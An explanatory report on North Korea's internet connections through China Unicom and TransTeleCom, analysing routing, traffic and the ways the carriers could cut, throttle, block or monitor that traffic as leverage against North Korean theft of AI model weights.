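# North Korea's internet links through China Unicom and Russia's TransTeleCom as leverage against the theft of AI model weights

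## What North Korea's internet is and who uses it

North Korea reaches the global internet through two foreign companies. China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese carrier, has connected the country since 2010. TransTeleCom, a subsidiary of the state-owned Russian Railways, added a second link in October 2017. Traffic to and from the country's own registered internet addresses now crosses one of these two networks.

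North Korea steals far more through hacking than any other government, and advanced AI models are a plausible target. The part of a model worth stealing is its weights, the numbers produced by training. A large model has many billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't see how it is used.

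North Korea has only two internet links, which run through China Unicom and TransTeleCom, companies controlled by the Chinese and Russian governments. Closing a link would stop North Korea from stealing model weights only if the thieves depend on it, and a government will close it only if it sees a reason to.

### What North Korean hackers have stolen so far

Cryptocurrency theft is the best-documented part of the record. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), counted at least $1.19 billion stolen in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, of which $1.4 billion came from a single exchange, Bybit. The team consists of eleven states that have reported on breaches of UN sanctions since the UN's expert panel ended in 2024, and its 2024 figure leaves out thefts that its members could not attribute to North Korea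 with a high degree of certainty. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, later put the 2025 total at just over $2 billion. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. That brought the 2026 total to $7.4 billion by the end of October, and the total since 2017 to $12.8 billion, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). The Binance theft equals 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product, according to Lee's *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a unit of North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency that also carried out the Bybit theft. Pyongyang denied involvement, according to CNN reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How North Korea Built the World's Best Army of Hackers* (2026).

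These totals depend on a handful of very large thefts. By TRM Labs' count, five of 100 incidents account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total would be roughly $1 billion, which is ordinary for recent years. This pattern matters for AI because a thief of model weights also needs to succeed only once.

Stolen money also differs from stolen weights because some of it can be frozen or recovered. TRM Labs reported that after the Binance theft, companies that issue stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, froze nearly $2.7 billion. Investigators can also trace stolen coins between accounts and seize some of them back, TRM's policy chief Ari Redbord told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance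 in biggest hack* (2026). Nobody can do this with a copied file, because the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies at no cost. Pressure on North Korea after a theft might bring back some money, but it cannot take back copied weights.

North Korean hackers steal files as well as cryptocurrency. The Monitoring Team described units that break into defence companies for designs and other technical information useful to the country's weapons programmes. Stealing model weights would resemble these thefts more than thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges. There are also signs that some of the hackers could use a model. The South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running AI models on one's own machines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North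 Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). Those programs mostly run models that anyone may download, many of them small enough for a good desktop computer. A leading laboratory's largest model would need far more hardware, so the finding is better evidence that Kimsuky is interested in running AI models than that it could run one that large.

### A closed network and an open one

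Most North Koreans never use the internet that the two carriers provide. Recorded Future's *North Korea's Ruling Elite Are Not Isolated* described three levels of access in 2017. South Korean media put the number of mobile devices in the country at up to 4 million, but those sold to ordinary people offered only calls and messages on a domestic network. A small minority, including university students, scientists and some officials, could use Kwangmyong, the state's domestic network, usually at shared computers in universities and internet cafes. Kwangmyong has sites and pages somewhat like the web's, but no connection to the outside.

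The third level is the global internet, which hardly anyone reaches. Recorded Future, a company that studies hacking groups, found no reliable count of users, and reporters' guesses went as low as "just a few dozen families". 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (October 2017) gives a somewhat longer list: major universities, government departments, large companies, foreigners with smartphones, the military's cyber units and, it is suspected, elite families. The two accounts are probably compatible, because a few dozen families may have a connection at home while many more people use one at work, under supervision.

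The separation between North Korea's domestic networks and the global internet complicates using the foreign links as leverage. If both foreign carriers closed their links, Kwangmyong and the domestic phone network would keep working, and ordinary people would lose nothing they now have. The loss would fall on the leadership, the institutions it trusts with access, foreign residents, and researchers abroad who read North Korean state media online.

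Recorded Future also examined what the privileged users did online from April 1 to July 6, 2017, using data from Team Cymru, a firm that collects internet traffic records. Games and streamed video or music made up 65 percent of the activity. People also checked Facebook, read Chinese news, and shopped on Amazon and Alibaba. They were busiest on weekdays from about nine in the morning until eight or nine at night. They hid less than one percent of their activity by means such as virtual private networks, which pass traffic through another computer to disguise where it comes from. On May 17, someone in the country began mining bitcoin. Almost none of the traffic looked like hacking, and the analysts inferred that most of the hackers were working from abroad. The data cover three months and are now nine years old, so these habits may well have changed.

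North Korea also had very little internet traffic. In the South China Morning Post's *North Korea barely wired so how did it become global hacking power*, Doug Madory, who then directed internet analysis at Oracle, compared the country's traffic to that of "a small corporate office".

### Star JV and its 1,024 addresses

Star Joint Venture, or Star JV, remains North Korea's only internet provider. It began as a partnership between the state's Korea Posts and Telecommunications Corporation and Loxley Pacific, a Thai firm.

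A computer that others can reach directly over the internet needs a numerical address, and regional registries hand these out in blocks. The registry for Asia and the Pacific gave Star JV the 1,024 addresses from 175.45.176.0 to 175.45.179.255, fewer than many universities have. The entry is dated December 2009 and gives a street address in Pyongyang, as nknetobserver showed in *Your Friendly North Korean Network Observer*. For the population of 24.9 million that Aben used in *The Internet in North Korea*, that is about one address for every 24,000 people.

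North Korea's 1,024 addresses can serve more than 1,024 users, since a whole building can share one. The pseudonymous nknetobserver, who began scanning the addresses two days after Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011, found that most computers sat behind equipment that let them share an address. The scans found web and mail servers, some running Red Star, North Korea's version of the Linux operating system, and an occasional laptop. The number of visible machines hardly rose over three years.

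North Korea also had two blocks of 256 addresses each on loan when nknetobserver wrote in about 2014, one from a Chinese carrier and one from a satellite company, SatGate. A lender can take such a block back. Star JV's own range is an allocation, which the company controls outright. If a carrier stopped serving Star JV, the company would keep those addresses but need someone else to connect them.

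These blocks may not be all of North Korea's internet. Aben, a data scientist at the registry for Europe and the Middle East, doubted that a leadership with so many enemies online would label all its connections as its own. He looked for unlabelled ones by checking which other addresses disappeared from the internet whenever Star JV's did. During an outage on August 20, 2015, two Chinese blocks showed a similar pattern. One was the block already known to be on loan, and the other had no North Korean label. But neither block followed Star JV's in an outage ten days earlier, and Aben considered the match far from conclusive. The 1,024 addresses are best treated as North Korea's declared internet, and the amount of undeclared use is unknown.

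### How traffic finds its way to Pyongyang

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each large one, called an autonomous system, has a single operator and its own number. Star JV's number is AS131279, China Unicom's is AS4837 and TransTeleCom's is AS20485.

Networks keep track of each other's addresses in prefixes, which are blocks of neighbouring addresses that share a single route. An address is 32 binary digits long, and the number after the slash in a prefix is how many of those digits are fixed. In 175.45.176.0/24, the first 24 are fixed and eight are free, which leaves 2⁸, or 256, addresses. Star JV's full range is a /22, which has ten free digits and therefore 1,024 addresses. The company announces it to other networks as four /24s.

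The Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, is the system by which neighbouring networks exchange this information. Suppose that a reader in Germany wants to open Naenara, a North Korean state website that nknetobserver found at 175.45.176.67. Long before the reader clicks, Star JV's router has sent China Unicom a message that amounts to "175.45.176.0/24 is here". China Unicom's routers add their own network's number to the front and pass the message to their neighbours. One of those neighbours might be a German carrier, which can go by AS64500, a number set aside for examples. Once the German carrier has added its number too, the path reads:

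64500 → 4837 → 131279

The reader's request follows the list from left to right, through the German carrier and China Unicom to Star JV. If the German carrier had picked the Russian route, the middle number would be 20485. Star JV's routers get the route for the reply to Germany from the same neighbours, through the same kind of message.

China Unicom and TransTeleCom are Star JV's upstream providers, the carriers that connect a smaller network to the rest of the internet. They sell transit, which means passing on the customer's announcements and carrying the traffic that then arrives. A network with many neighbours can lose one with little effect, but Star JV has only two. If neither passed on its announcements, routers elsewhere would have no path to its addresses and would discard anything sent there, even if all the cables and computers in North Korea still worked.

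North Korea also created some of this dependence itself. When Aben checked in 2015, the only two working servers that translated names ending in .kp, the country's domain, into numerical addresses were in the same /24. If that /24 became unreachable, computers abroad could no longer query either server for North Korean names.

Because BGP messages spread from network to network, outsiders can collect them and see within minutes when North Korea's connections appear or disappear. They see less than an engineer at either carrier would. A path from 4837 to 131279 shows that the two networks exchange traffic but, as Aben pointed out, not whether they use one cable or several, or how much those cables can carry.

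## The Chinese and Russian links, route by route

### From one link to two

North Korea registered its addresses in December 2009 but did not use them for most of a year. By October 10, 2010, network engineers, including Morrow (2010) in *Internet in DPRK / North Korea*, had noticed the new network and were discussing it on a mailing list.

For the next seven years Star JV relied almost entirely on China Unicom, over a connection that nknetobserver places on the Chinese border. Madory writes in CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) that the only exception he knew of was Intelsat, an international satellite operator, which carried part of Star JV's traffic between 2012 and 2013. The satellite link may have lasted longer, since Cloudmark, a security company, still described Star JV as reachable through Intelsat in 2015, according to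 The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017). But when Aben looked at the BGP data in August of that year, he found only China Unicom, so by then the satellite link was probably a backup at most.

The Russian link appeared on October 1, 2017, a Sunday. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2017), in *Deuxième lien Internet pour la Corée du Nord, ça se voit où ?*, found an early sign of it in a public archive of BGP messages. The message has a time stamp of 09:07:51 UTC, which 38 North rounded to 09:08, and contains this path:

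18106 → 20485 → 131279

Star JV had announced some of its addresses to TransTeleCom, number 20485, and TransTeleCom had passed the announcement on to another network.

TransTeleCom's fibre runs beside Russia's railways, and a map on the company's website showed a line from Vladivostok to the North Korean border. 38 North therefore presumed that the cable crosses the Tumen River on the Friendship Bridge, a railway bridge between Khasan in Russia and Tumangang in North Korea. In 2017 this was the only crossing between the two countries. There is now also a road bridge, and *Russia, North Korea to operate 14 trips daily on bus route* (Sokolin, 2026) reported plans for regular buses over it. A cable on the new bridge would give North Korea a spare, but it would still lead to Russia. Inside North Korea, the traffic presumably travels to Pyongyang over the national fibre backbone, which 38 North's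 *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) traces to a United Nations project of the early 1990s.

TransTeleCom would not confirm that it had begun carrying North Korea's internet traffic. It said only that it had "historically" had a connection to North Korea's network, under a 2009 agreement with Korea Posts and Telecommunications Corporation, the state company behind Star JV. The statement, quoted in Business Insider's *A state-sponsored Russian company is providing internet for North Korea*, describes a "junction of trunk networks", which are long-distance lines that can carry phone calls as well as data. The two countries may therefore have had a physical link for years before Star JV used it for the internet, and the 2017 change could have been mostly a change in router settings. However, *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations*, by the security company Trend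 Micro, cites reports that the cable went over the bridge only in 2017.

North Korea had good reason to want a second carrier. Martyn Williams, who broke the story with Madory, wrote in North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* that when the country had only the Chinese link, one attack could have knocked all of it offline. Beijing had also begun pressing Chinese companies to stop doing business with North Koreans, so North Korea might have lost that link. The Russian link came up just after a US cyber attack on North Korean hackers was due to end.

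### Which carrier serves which addresses

Star JV can announce each of its four /24s to either carrier or to both, and each carrier decides whether to pass the announcement on. At first TransTeleCom announced three of them, all but 175.45.177.0/24. After about an hour TransTeleCom's routes disappeared, which made all four prefixes unstable. The three routes then came back, but by October 4 only 175.45.178.0/24 was still using the Russian link.

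Two later Recorded Future reports are *Shifting Patterns in Internet Use* (2018), which covers March to August 2018, and *How North Korea Revolutionized the Internet as a Tool for Rogue Regimes* (2020), which covers January to October 2019. Madory, working for the network-monitoring company Kentik, traced two of the prefixes while investigating a routing error in March 2025 (*North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, 2025). The *AS131279* page on IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, shows a trace to a third prefix from early 2026.

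| Prefix | October 4, 2017 | Mid-2018 | Late 2019 | Latest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175.45.176.0/24 | China | China | China | China (March 2025) |
| 175.45.177.0/24 | China | China | Russia | Russia (March 2025) |
| 175.45.178.0/24 | Russia | Russia | Russia | China, as seen from Hong Kong (early 2026) |
| 175.45.179.0/24 | China | China | China | China (2019) |

**175.45.176.0/24** holds most of North Korea's public websites, including those of the state news agency KCNA, the newspaper Rodong Sinmun and the airline Air Koryo. IPinfo's *North Korea* lists 67 domain names on 17 of Star JV's addresses, 13 of them in this prefix. Madory found that the rest of the internet reached this prefix only through China.

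The other four addresses with websites are in **175.45.177.0/24**. Recorded Future saw this prefix move completely from China Unicom to TransTeleCom in mid-September 2019, and Madory still found it only on the Russian link in 2025. IPinfo's early 2026 tests are consistent with this, since the addresses that answered were responding to computers in Vladivostok and Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east.

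The evidence on **175.45.178.0/24** is harder to interpret. When Trend Micro studied North Korea's traffic in 2017, tourists and foreign residents were browsing from addresses in this prefix. It was the first to use the Russian link for any length of time, and Recorded Future still placed it there in 2019. Yet IPinfo's trace from Hong Kong reached it through China Unicom. Star JV may have moved the prefix back to China Unicom, or may have been announcing it through both carriers all along. The 2018 report allows for the second possibility, because it describes the other three prefixes as "exclusively" Chinese but doesn't describe this one as exclusively Russian. A single trace shows only the path from one starting point, and a computer in Moscow might well have reached the same address through TransTeleCom.

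Some of this prefix may not be in North Korea. One of its addresses, 175.45.178.141, answered a test message from Hong Kong in 6.39 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two ends. Whatever answered was therefore within about 640 kilometres of Hong Kong, while Pyongyang is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Either someone is using a North Korean address in or near southern China, or equipment there replies on behalf of a computer further away. Another address in the prefix, 175.45.178.161, could easily be in Pyongyang, because its reply took 154 milliseconds, including 57 for the stretch beyond the last visible router.

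The evidence for **175.45.179.0/24** is old. Recorded Future reported in 2018 that it went only through China Unicom, and the 2020 report gives no sign that this had changed. IPinfo lists no websites hosted on its addresses, and none of them answered the company's test messages. The range may be little used, or its users may be behind equipment that ignores such messages.

As of early 2026, both carriers were still serving Star JV. It appears that one of its four prefixes depends on China, one depends on Russia, one may have a route through each, and the last was routed through China when researchers last reported on it. CAIDA's *AS 131279*, an entry in an American research centre's ranking of networks, also lists four prefixes and two providers.

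### Cenbong Holdings

The Chinese link now runs through an additional company. In October 2017, Bortzmeyer recorded a path to 175.45.176.0/24 that ended in 4837 → 131279, so China Unicom was exchanging routes with Star JV directly. By March 2025 Madory saw another network between them, AS134544, which belongs to Cenbong Int'l Holdings Limited. A request from the German reader in the earlier example would now follow this path to a North Korean website:

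64500 → 4837 → 134544 → 131279

IPinfo accordingly lists Cenbong and TransTeleCom, not China Unicom, as Star JV's two upstream providers.

Little about Cenbong is public. A separate IPinfo entry shows Star JV as the only network that buys transit from it, which is unusual for a carrier. BigDataCloud's *ACTIVE IPV4 PREFIXES AS134544 CENBONGT-AS-AP* lists seven /24s of its own, or 1,792 addresses, which is more than North Korea has. Five of the six that answered IPinfo's test messages did so from Hong Kong in about two milliseconds or less, which puts the equipment in or near the city, and the sixth answered from Guangzhou. Routing records show which networks connect to each other but not who owns them, so Cenbong could be a reseller that happens to have one customer, or someone could have set it up for North Korea.

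These timings also suggest that the Chinese link may join the wider internet in southern China. An address in 175.45.176.0/24 answered a probe sent from Hong Kong in about 64 milliseconds, not much more than the 57 milliseconds that the last stretch to 175.45.178.161 took. This would fit a line that runs from Pyongyang across the border and the length of China to Cenbong's routers in the south. This inference rests on only a few measurements, and slow equipment could produce the same delays.

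Madory found that every route to 175.45.176.0/24 still passed through the state-owned China Unicom after Cenbong's arrival, so North Korea still depends on that carrier. But Cenbong can now break the link too. It could also, in principle, buy transit from another carrier, and then China Unicom could no longer close the Chinese route alone.

### The claim that Russia carried 60 percent

Soon after the Russian link appeared, Business Insider, citing Reuters, wrote that analysts believed it was handling around 60 percent of North Korea's internet traffic. RFE/RL also reported that TransTeleCom's traffic had overtaken the Chinese connection's. If these reports were right, Russia was carrying the larger share of the country's internet traffic within days.

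The number probably didn't measure traffic. Bortzmeyer came across it as a share of North Korea's internet *capacity* and called it probably pure speculation. The security firm Wapack Labs (2017) gave the same 60/40 split as a "route allocation", which is a more plausible origin, because anyone can count how many of the publicly recorded BGP paths go through each carrier. If ten observers each record one path to each of the four prefixes, and 24 of those 40 paths go through TransTeleCom, its share of the routes is 60 percent, however much traffic it carries. Wapack Labs also credited China Unicom with 100 percent of North Korea's routing under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, although IPinfo now finds that Star JV has no IPv6 addresses.

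A route also shows only that a carrier has offered to deliver traffic. On October 3, 2017, Bortzmeyer used three measuring devices inside TransTeleCom's network to trace the path to 175.45.176.15, a North Korean name server in a prefix that TransTeleCom had announced two days earlier. The traffic went through Level 3, an American carrier, then Verizon and China Unicom, so TransTeleCom wasn't using the route it had announced. The next day he traced an address in 175.45.178.0/24, and the traffic went straight from TransTeleCom to Star JV, in about 130 milliseconds from Moscow.

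Prefixes of equal size can carry very different amounts of traffic, even where a carrier uses the routes it announces. Recorded Future calculated that two addresses on the Chinese side, 175.45.176.15 and 175.45.176.16, handled 30 percent of all North Korean traffic over nearly three years. The announcements that outsiders can see affect only how traffic reaches North Korea. Star JV chooses separately how its traffic leaves, so a request can arrive through one carrier and the reply can go out through the other.

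Recorded Future's own estimates are better evidence because they are based on traffic records. They put TransTeleCom's share at 36 percent in early 2018 and 45 percent in late 2019, after 175.45.177.0/24 had moved to TransTeleCom. The move doubled the number of addresses on the Russian link, but the Russian share rose by only nine percentage points. These figures may still be too high, because the analysts seem to have added up the traffic of the prefixes that each carrier served. If 175.45.178.0/24 also had a route through China, some of the traffic they attributed to the Russian link went through China.

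### How much the links carry

No public source gives the capacity of either link. *North Korea Gets Second Route to Internet Via Russia Link* (Alpeyev, 2017), Bloomberg's report on the Russian connection, cites the security company FireEye as suggesting that bandwidth had "possibly doubled". One could guess as much from the increase from one link to two, without knowing the size of either. Routing data can't establish the capacity, because a carrier can increase it by changing the equipment at the ends of a cable without changing the routes.

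The volume of traffic is slightly better known. Recorded Future found that activity to and from North Korean networks nearly quadrupled between early 2017 and late 2019. Its analysts attributed the growth partly to the Russian link and partly to changes inside the country. Star JV had begun using previously idle addresses and had set up new mail, file and name servers. In June 2019 its administrators moved the name servers for one domain away from the two overloaded addresses in 175.45.176.0/24. The analysts also thought the leadership had come to use the internet more for work than for entertainment.

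Together, the two estimates suggest that the Russian link did not reduce North Korea's use of the Chinese one. If total traffic in late 2019 was almost four times its early 2017 level and China Unicom carried 55 percent of it, the Chinese link was carrying about twice as much as the whole country had used before the Russian link existed.

The growth started from a very low level, however, as Madory's comparison with a small corporate office suggests. The figures are percentages of an unstated amount, and they are seven years old. Because they come from samples of traffic collected outside the country, they show a trend better than a total.

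### Connections under other names

Some of North Korea's internet use relies on addresses other than Star JV's. The Chinese address block it has on loan is 210.52.109.0/24, which China Unicom owns. The block's registration carries the initials of Korea Posts and Telecommunications. In 2017 Trend Micro listed the block as used by North Korea, and Recorded Future did the same in 2018 and 2020.

The satellite block, 77.94.35.0/24, is more doubtful. Recorded Future named it in both reports as a way for the elite to get online, and traced it to a Russian satellite company and then to SatGate in Lebanon. But to Aben, the satellite registrations already looked out of date in 2015. Trend Micro noted that several satellite companies cover the country and that it did not know who was allowed to use them. A satellite customer may also use the operator's ordinary addresses, which are not marked as North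 Korean.

TransTeleCom has a larger set of such addresses near the border. It registered the block 188.43.136.0/24 in Khabarovsk, a city in Russia's far east, under the name KPOST-NET2 on September 12, 2017, 19 days before its link to Star JV appeared. It registered three more blocks in Khasan, the town at the railway bridge, in June 2023, September 2024 and December 2024, under the names SKYFREIGHT-NET and KPOST-NET. The four blocks hold 1,024 addresses, as many as Star JV has. Trend Micro has linked them, along with five individual TransTeleCom addresses, to North Korean hacking.

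The names and the date of the first block suggest that the blocks are related to Korea Posts, but the place name in a registration doesn't show where the users are. They could be in an office in Khasan or across the river, connected by a longer cable. Either way, the blocks are part of TransTeleCom's own network, AS20485. If the company stopped announcing Star JV's prefixes, these addresses would stay online until it shut them off too.

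Databases that assign addresses to countries are little help in finding the rest. IPinfo counts 2,312 addresses in North Korea, more than twice Star JV's total. IP2Location's *Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of)* includes 512 addresses belonging to Orange Business Services and four belonging to Intelsat. Such entries can be wrong. In 2017 Trend Micro found that VPN companies had labelled servers in the Czech Republic, Luxembourg and the United States as North Korean, apparently so that customers could pretend to be browsing from North Korea.

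Outsiders also cannot see a private line that a carrier provides without announcing it publicly. Aben found a possible sign of one in August 2015, when between 20 and 35 percent of his test queries to North Korea's two name servers still got answers after all four of the country's prefixes had disappeared from BGP. He suggested that some networks might have kept a route to North Korea that they did not pass on to others, or that someone might have been running fake name servers. When he traced the paths during another outage that month, several networks could still reach the servers. If those routes were real, a carrier could remove North Korea from the public internet and still leave it connected to the carrier's own network.

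## What a carrier can do to a network that depends on it

Everything that crosses the Chinese or Russian link passes through equipment that China Unicom or TransTeleCom runs, so each company can do more than turn its link off. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the operating authority of China Unicom's American subsidiary in 2022, it found that the subsidiary had opportunities to "access, monitor, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" American communications. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) repeats the finding. China Unicom and TransTeleCom have the same opportunities with North Korean traffic, and they could also warn the people whom North Korean hackers are attacking.

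### Dropping the routes

A carrier can take North Korean addresses off its link by no longer passing on Star JV's route announcements. An engineer at China Unicom could do this without touching a cable, either by filtering out Star JV's prefixes or by closing the BGP connection with Cenbong. Routers elsewhere would delete the path through China Unicom within minutes.

Users in Pyongyang and outside observers would quickly notice a cutoff. CAIDA's *North Korean Internet outages observed* (2014) gave the public a view of the country's four prefixes with a delay of only 30 minutes. Such a view shows that a route has disappeared but not why, since a power failure or a mistake in Pyongyang can look the same as a deliberate cutoff.

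A carrier could also hide that it had cut off a network. If China Unicom kept announcing North Korea's routes but discarded the traffic, public BGP records would look normal, and only someone who sent test messages would find that they stopped inside China Unicom's network.

A cut would hurt North Korea's elite and foreign residents, but also foreign governments that use the link against North Korea. The Register pointed out in 2017 that a complete cutoff would deny the United States a route for its own cyber attacks. If one carrier cut its link, North Korea could move the affected IP addresses to the other carrier, but only with that carrier's consent.

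### Slowing the connection

A carrier can limit a network's speed by having its routers discard traffic above a set rate. A limit of 10 megabits per second would still let through about 108 gigabytes a day. Typing commands to a distant computer takes perhaps a thousandth of that speed, so lowering the limit would disrupt the games and video that made up most North Korean activity in 2017 long before it stopped a hacker.

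If a carrier slowed one link, North Koreans would notice the delay but might not know the cause. Outsiders would have even more trouble identifying it, because the BGP routes would not change. After an outage in August 2015, Aben saw North Korea's name servers answer fewer queries than before, and could only guess whether the servwere busier or the link was full. A deliberate limit would have looked much the same. Star JV could check more easily by sending the same file over both links and comparing the times. It could then move its heaviest traffic to the faster link, but everyone still using the slow one, including foreign residents, would face delays.

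### Blocking chosen addresses or services

Every packet carries its destination address and usually a port number, which identifies the program the packet is for on the receiving computer. A carrier can discard packets based on either. For example, it could block an AI company's servers or the ports that remote-control programs normally use. It could also misroute a request, so that the user reaches a different server or none. Most connections need packets in both directions, so a carrier that handles only the requests or only the replies can still break the connection.

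North Korean users would soon work out what had happened, because some sites would fail while others worked. People who monitor BGP would see no change. The block could also cut off unrelated sites, since cloud companies often serve many customers from one IP address.

Blocking particular addresses is probably the easiest measure to get around. If China Unicom blocks a laboratory's servers, a hacker in Pyongyang can reach them through a rented computer in Singapore, known as a relay server. China Unicom sees only the Singapore address, and if it blocks that too, the hacker can rent another relay. A carrier could prevent this by allowing connections only to a list of approved addresses, but then almost every user would lose nearly as much access as in a complete cut.

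### Recording the traffic

A carrier can copy all the traffic or keep only a summary of each connection, called a flow record, which gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the start and end times, and the number of bytes. Copying everything would take little storage because North Korea uses so little internet. A constant 100 megabits per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, comes to about 1.1 terabytes a day, so one large hard disk would hold more than two weeks of traffic.

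Encryption would make most of the contents unreadable, but the carrier could still see when packets travel, how many there are, and the addresses routers need to deliver them. On an ordinary encrypted web connection, the carrier sees the site's address and often its name. If the user goes through a virtual private network or a relay server, the carrier sees that server's address instead of the site's.

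The times and sizes of transfers can still reveal a lot. Suppose a Pyongyang address exchanges a few kilobytes at a time with the Singapore relay all night, then receives 40 gigabytes from it at four in the morning. The carrier can't read the file or see where the relay got it. But if a company had lost 40 gigabytes to the same relay an hour earlier, comparing its records with the carrier's would show the match. A careful thief could prevent this by waiting, splitting the file up or leaving it abroad. The carrier's records also wouldn't identify the person behind a shared address.

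China Unicom and TransTeleCom could keep complete records of whatever crosses their own links to North Korea. Outside companies have drawn conclusions from much less. Goh's *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Madory saw waves of traffic to North Korea start at the same moment from Vietnam, Venezuela and elsewhere, and concluded that someone was flooding the country's network. Madory had only part of the traffic and could not tell who was behind the attack. For a similar attack in January 2022, Team Cymru's *Insights into North Korean ‘Internet Outages’* narrowed the method down to port 123, which computers normally use to set their clocks.

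A carrier could record North Korea's traffic without North Korea or anyone outside noticing. Embassies that use the connection would lose privacy too. North Korea can encrypt its traffic, use relays and split its work between the two carriers, but it can't check whether either company is already monitoring it.

### Warning the victims

A carrier that sees a North Korean address connecting to a company's servers could warn the company. This works best against careless hackers who connect directly. If the hacker uses a relay, the carrier can warn only the firm that rents it out, which would then have to look up where the relay connected next. Each step takes time, and the Binance thieves did most of their work in about 20 minutes. A warning has a better chance of arriving in time if the intruder has to search a network for files, because that may take longer.

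If a carrier warned the victim, North Korea would find out only when it lost access, and even then might not know how its hackers had been detected. The public would know only if the victim disclosed it. Few other people would be harmed, apart from an occasional foreign resident whose traffic looked suspicious. Once the hackers suspected a leak, they could change relays or switch to the other carrier's link.

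### If one carrier cuts and the other does not

The table assumes that the prefixes still use the carriers on which researchers last saw them.

| Who cuts | What happens at first | What failover could restore | Who can still watch these links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | All four prefixes work | Nothing to restore | Each carrier, for its own share |
| China alone | 175.45.176.0/24 and probably 175.45.179.0/24 disappear; 175.45.178.0/24 survives if it has a Russian route | All four prefixes, through Russia | Russia |
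| Russia alone | 175.45.177.0/24 disappears; 175.45.178.0/24 survives if it has a Chinese route | All four prefixes, through China | China |
| Both | All four prefixes disappear | Nothing on these links | Nobody |

Failover is the move of traffic to a second link when the first stops working. If China Unicom dropped 175.45.176.0/24, which holds most of the state's websites, it would go roughly as follows:

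1. China Unicom's routers withdraw the route, the withdrawal spreads from network to network, and the websites become unreachable from abroad.
2. Star JV announces the prefix to TransTeleCom. Routers can do this automatically, but Madory found in 2025 that Star JV was passing this prefix only to Cenbong, so an engineer in Pyongyang may have to change a setting.
3. TransTeleCom accepts the announcement. Carriers commonly keep a list of the prefixes that each customer may announce and ignore any others, so someone at TransTeleCom may have to add this one.
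4. TransTeleCom passes the route to its neighbours, and requests begin to arrive through Russia.
5. Star JV sends its replies out through Russia as well.

China Unicom and TransTeleCom have already done most of this, since each has at some point announced all four of North Korea's prefixes, although TransTeleCom did not always deliver the traffic.

Outsiders don't know whether either link could carry all of North Korea's traffic. If Russia still carried 45 percent of it, as Recorded Future estimated for late 2019, cutting the Chinese link would more than double the load on the Russian one, and cutting the Russian link would raise the load on the Chinese one by about four-fifths. North Korea would also find it hard to move the addresses it borrows from China Unicom to another carrier, because China Unicom could refuse to let that carrier announce them.

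Until October 2017, China could take North Korea off the internet almost by itself. Now it can do so only if TransTeleCom refuses to take the extra routes, and Russia would likewise need China Unicom to refuse. When the Russian link appeared, Bryce Boland of FireEye said that disconnecting North Korea "just became much more difficult", according to Security Affairs' *Russian firm provides North Korea with second Internet route*.

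A government that cuts its link alone also strengthens the other government's position. If China closed its link and Russia took over the traffic, Russia would see all of it and control the only remaining link. North Korea therefore has to fear a Chinese threat only as far as it expects Russia to go along. North Korea can also get around slowing or blocking by moving traffic to the other carrier. Either carrier can record traffic without the other government's help, but only the share it carries.

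### Satellite as the last resort

If both carriers cut service, North Korea could turn to a satellite operator, as it did with Intelsat in 2012 and 2013. Star JV could have the operator announce its prefixes, in which case outsiders would see the operator's AS number in the BGP path. It could also use the operator's own addresses, which aren't marked as North Korean.

A satellite link would be a poor replacement for the whole network. Intelsat's traditional satellites stay about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A request and its reply must each travel up and back down, which takes at least 0.48 seconds, compared with about 0.06 seconds for the fibre route from Hong Kong. The satellite link would be slow but usable for email or for controlling a computer abroad. Satellites in low orbits are much faster, but their operators can usually locate a terminal and turn it off. Every operator is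 also subject to some government, so North Korea would still depend on a connection that foreigners could cut off.

### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives a general account of this sort of power. It argues that financial and information networks tend to grow lopsided because newcomers join where most others already are. A few members become hubs that everyone else finds hard to avoid. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

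Their two main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and cut others off from it, as long as they agreed. The United States could also monitor the internet, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be disconnected.

Both powers exist on North Korea's links, and the Chinese and Russian governments meet the condition about authority because they control the carriers. But China Unicom and TransTeleCom have this power because Star JV connects to so few networks, not because many networks connect to them, as with a hub. Cenbong, which isn't a hub and has only one known customer, could break the Chinese link just as well as China Unicom could.

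A better fit is Farrell and Newman's separate category of bilateral dependence, in which one state relies on another for something it can't get elsewhere. The United States can use its place in global finance to penalise foreign firms that deal with Iran, even if they have no presence in America, whereas China can use Star JV's link to put pressure only on North Korea and the few foreigners who use it.

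The power to watch traffic and the power to cut it off also conflict more in a small network. The owner of a large hub can shut out one bank and keep watching the rest, but if China closes its link to North Korea, it has no traffic left to watch on that link.

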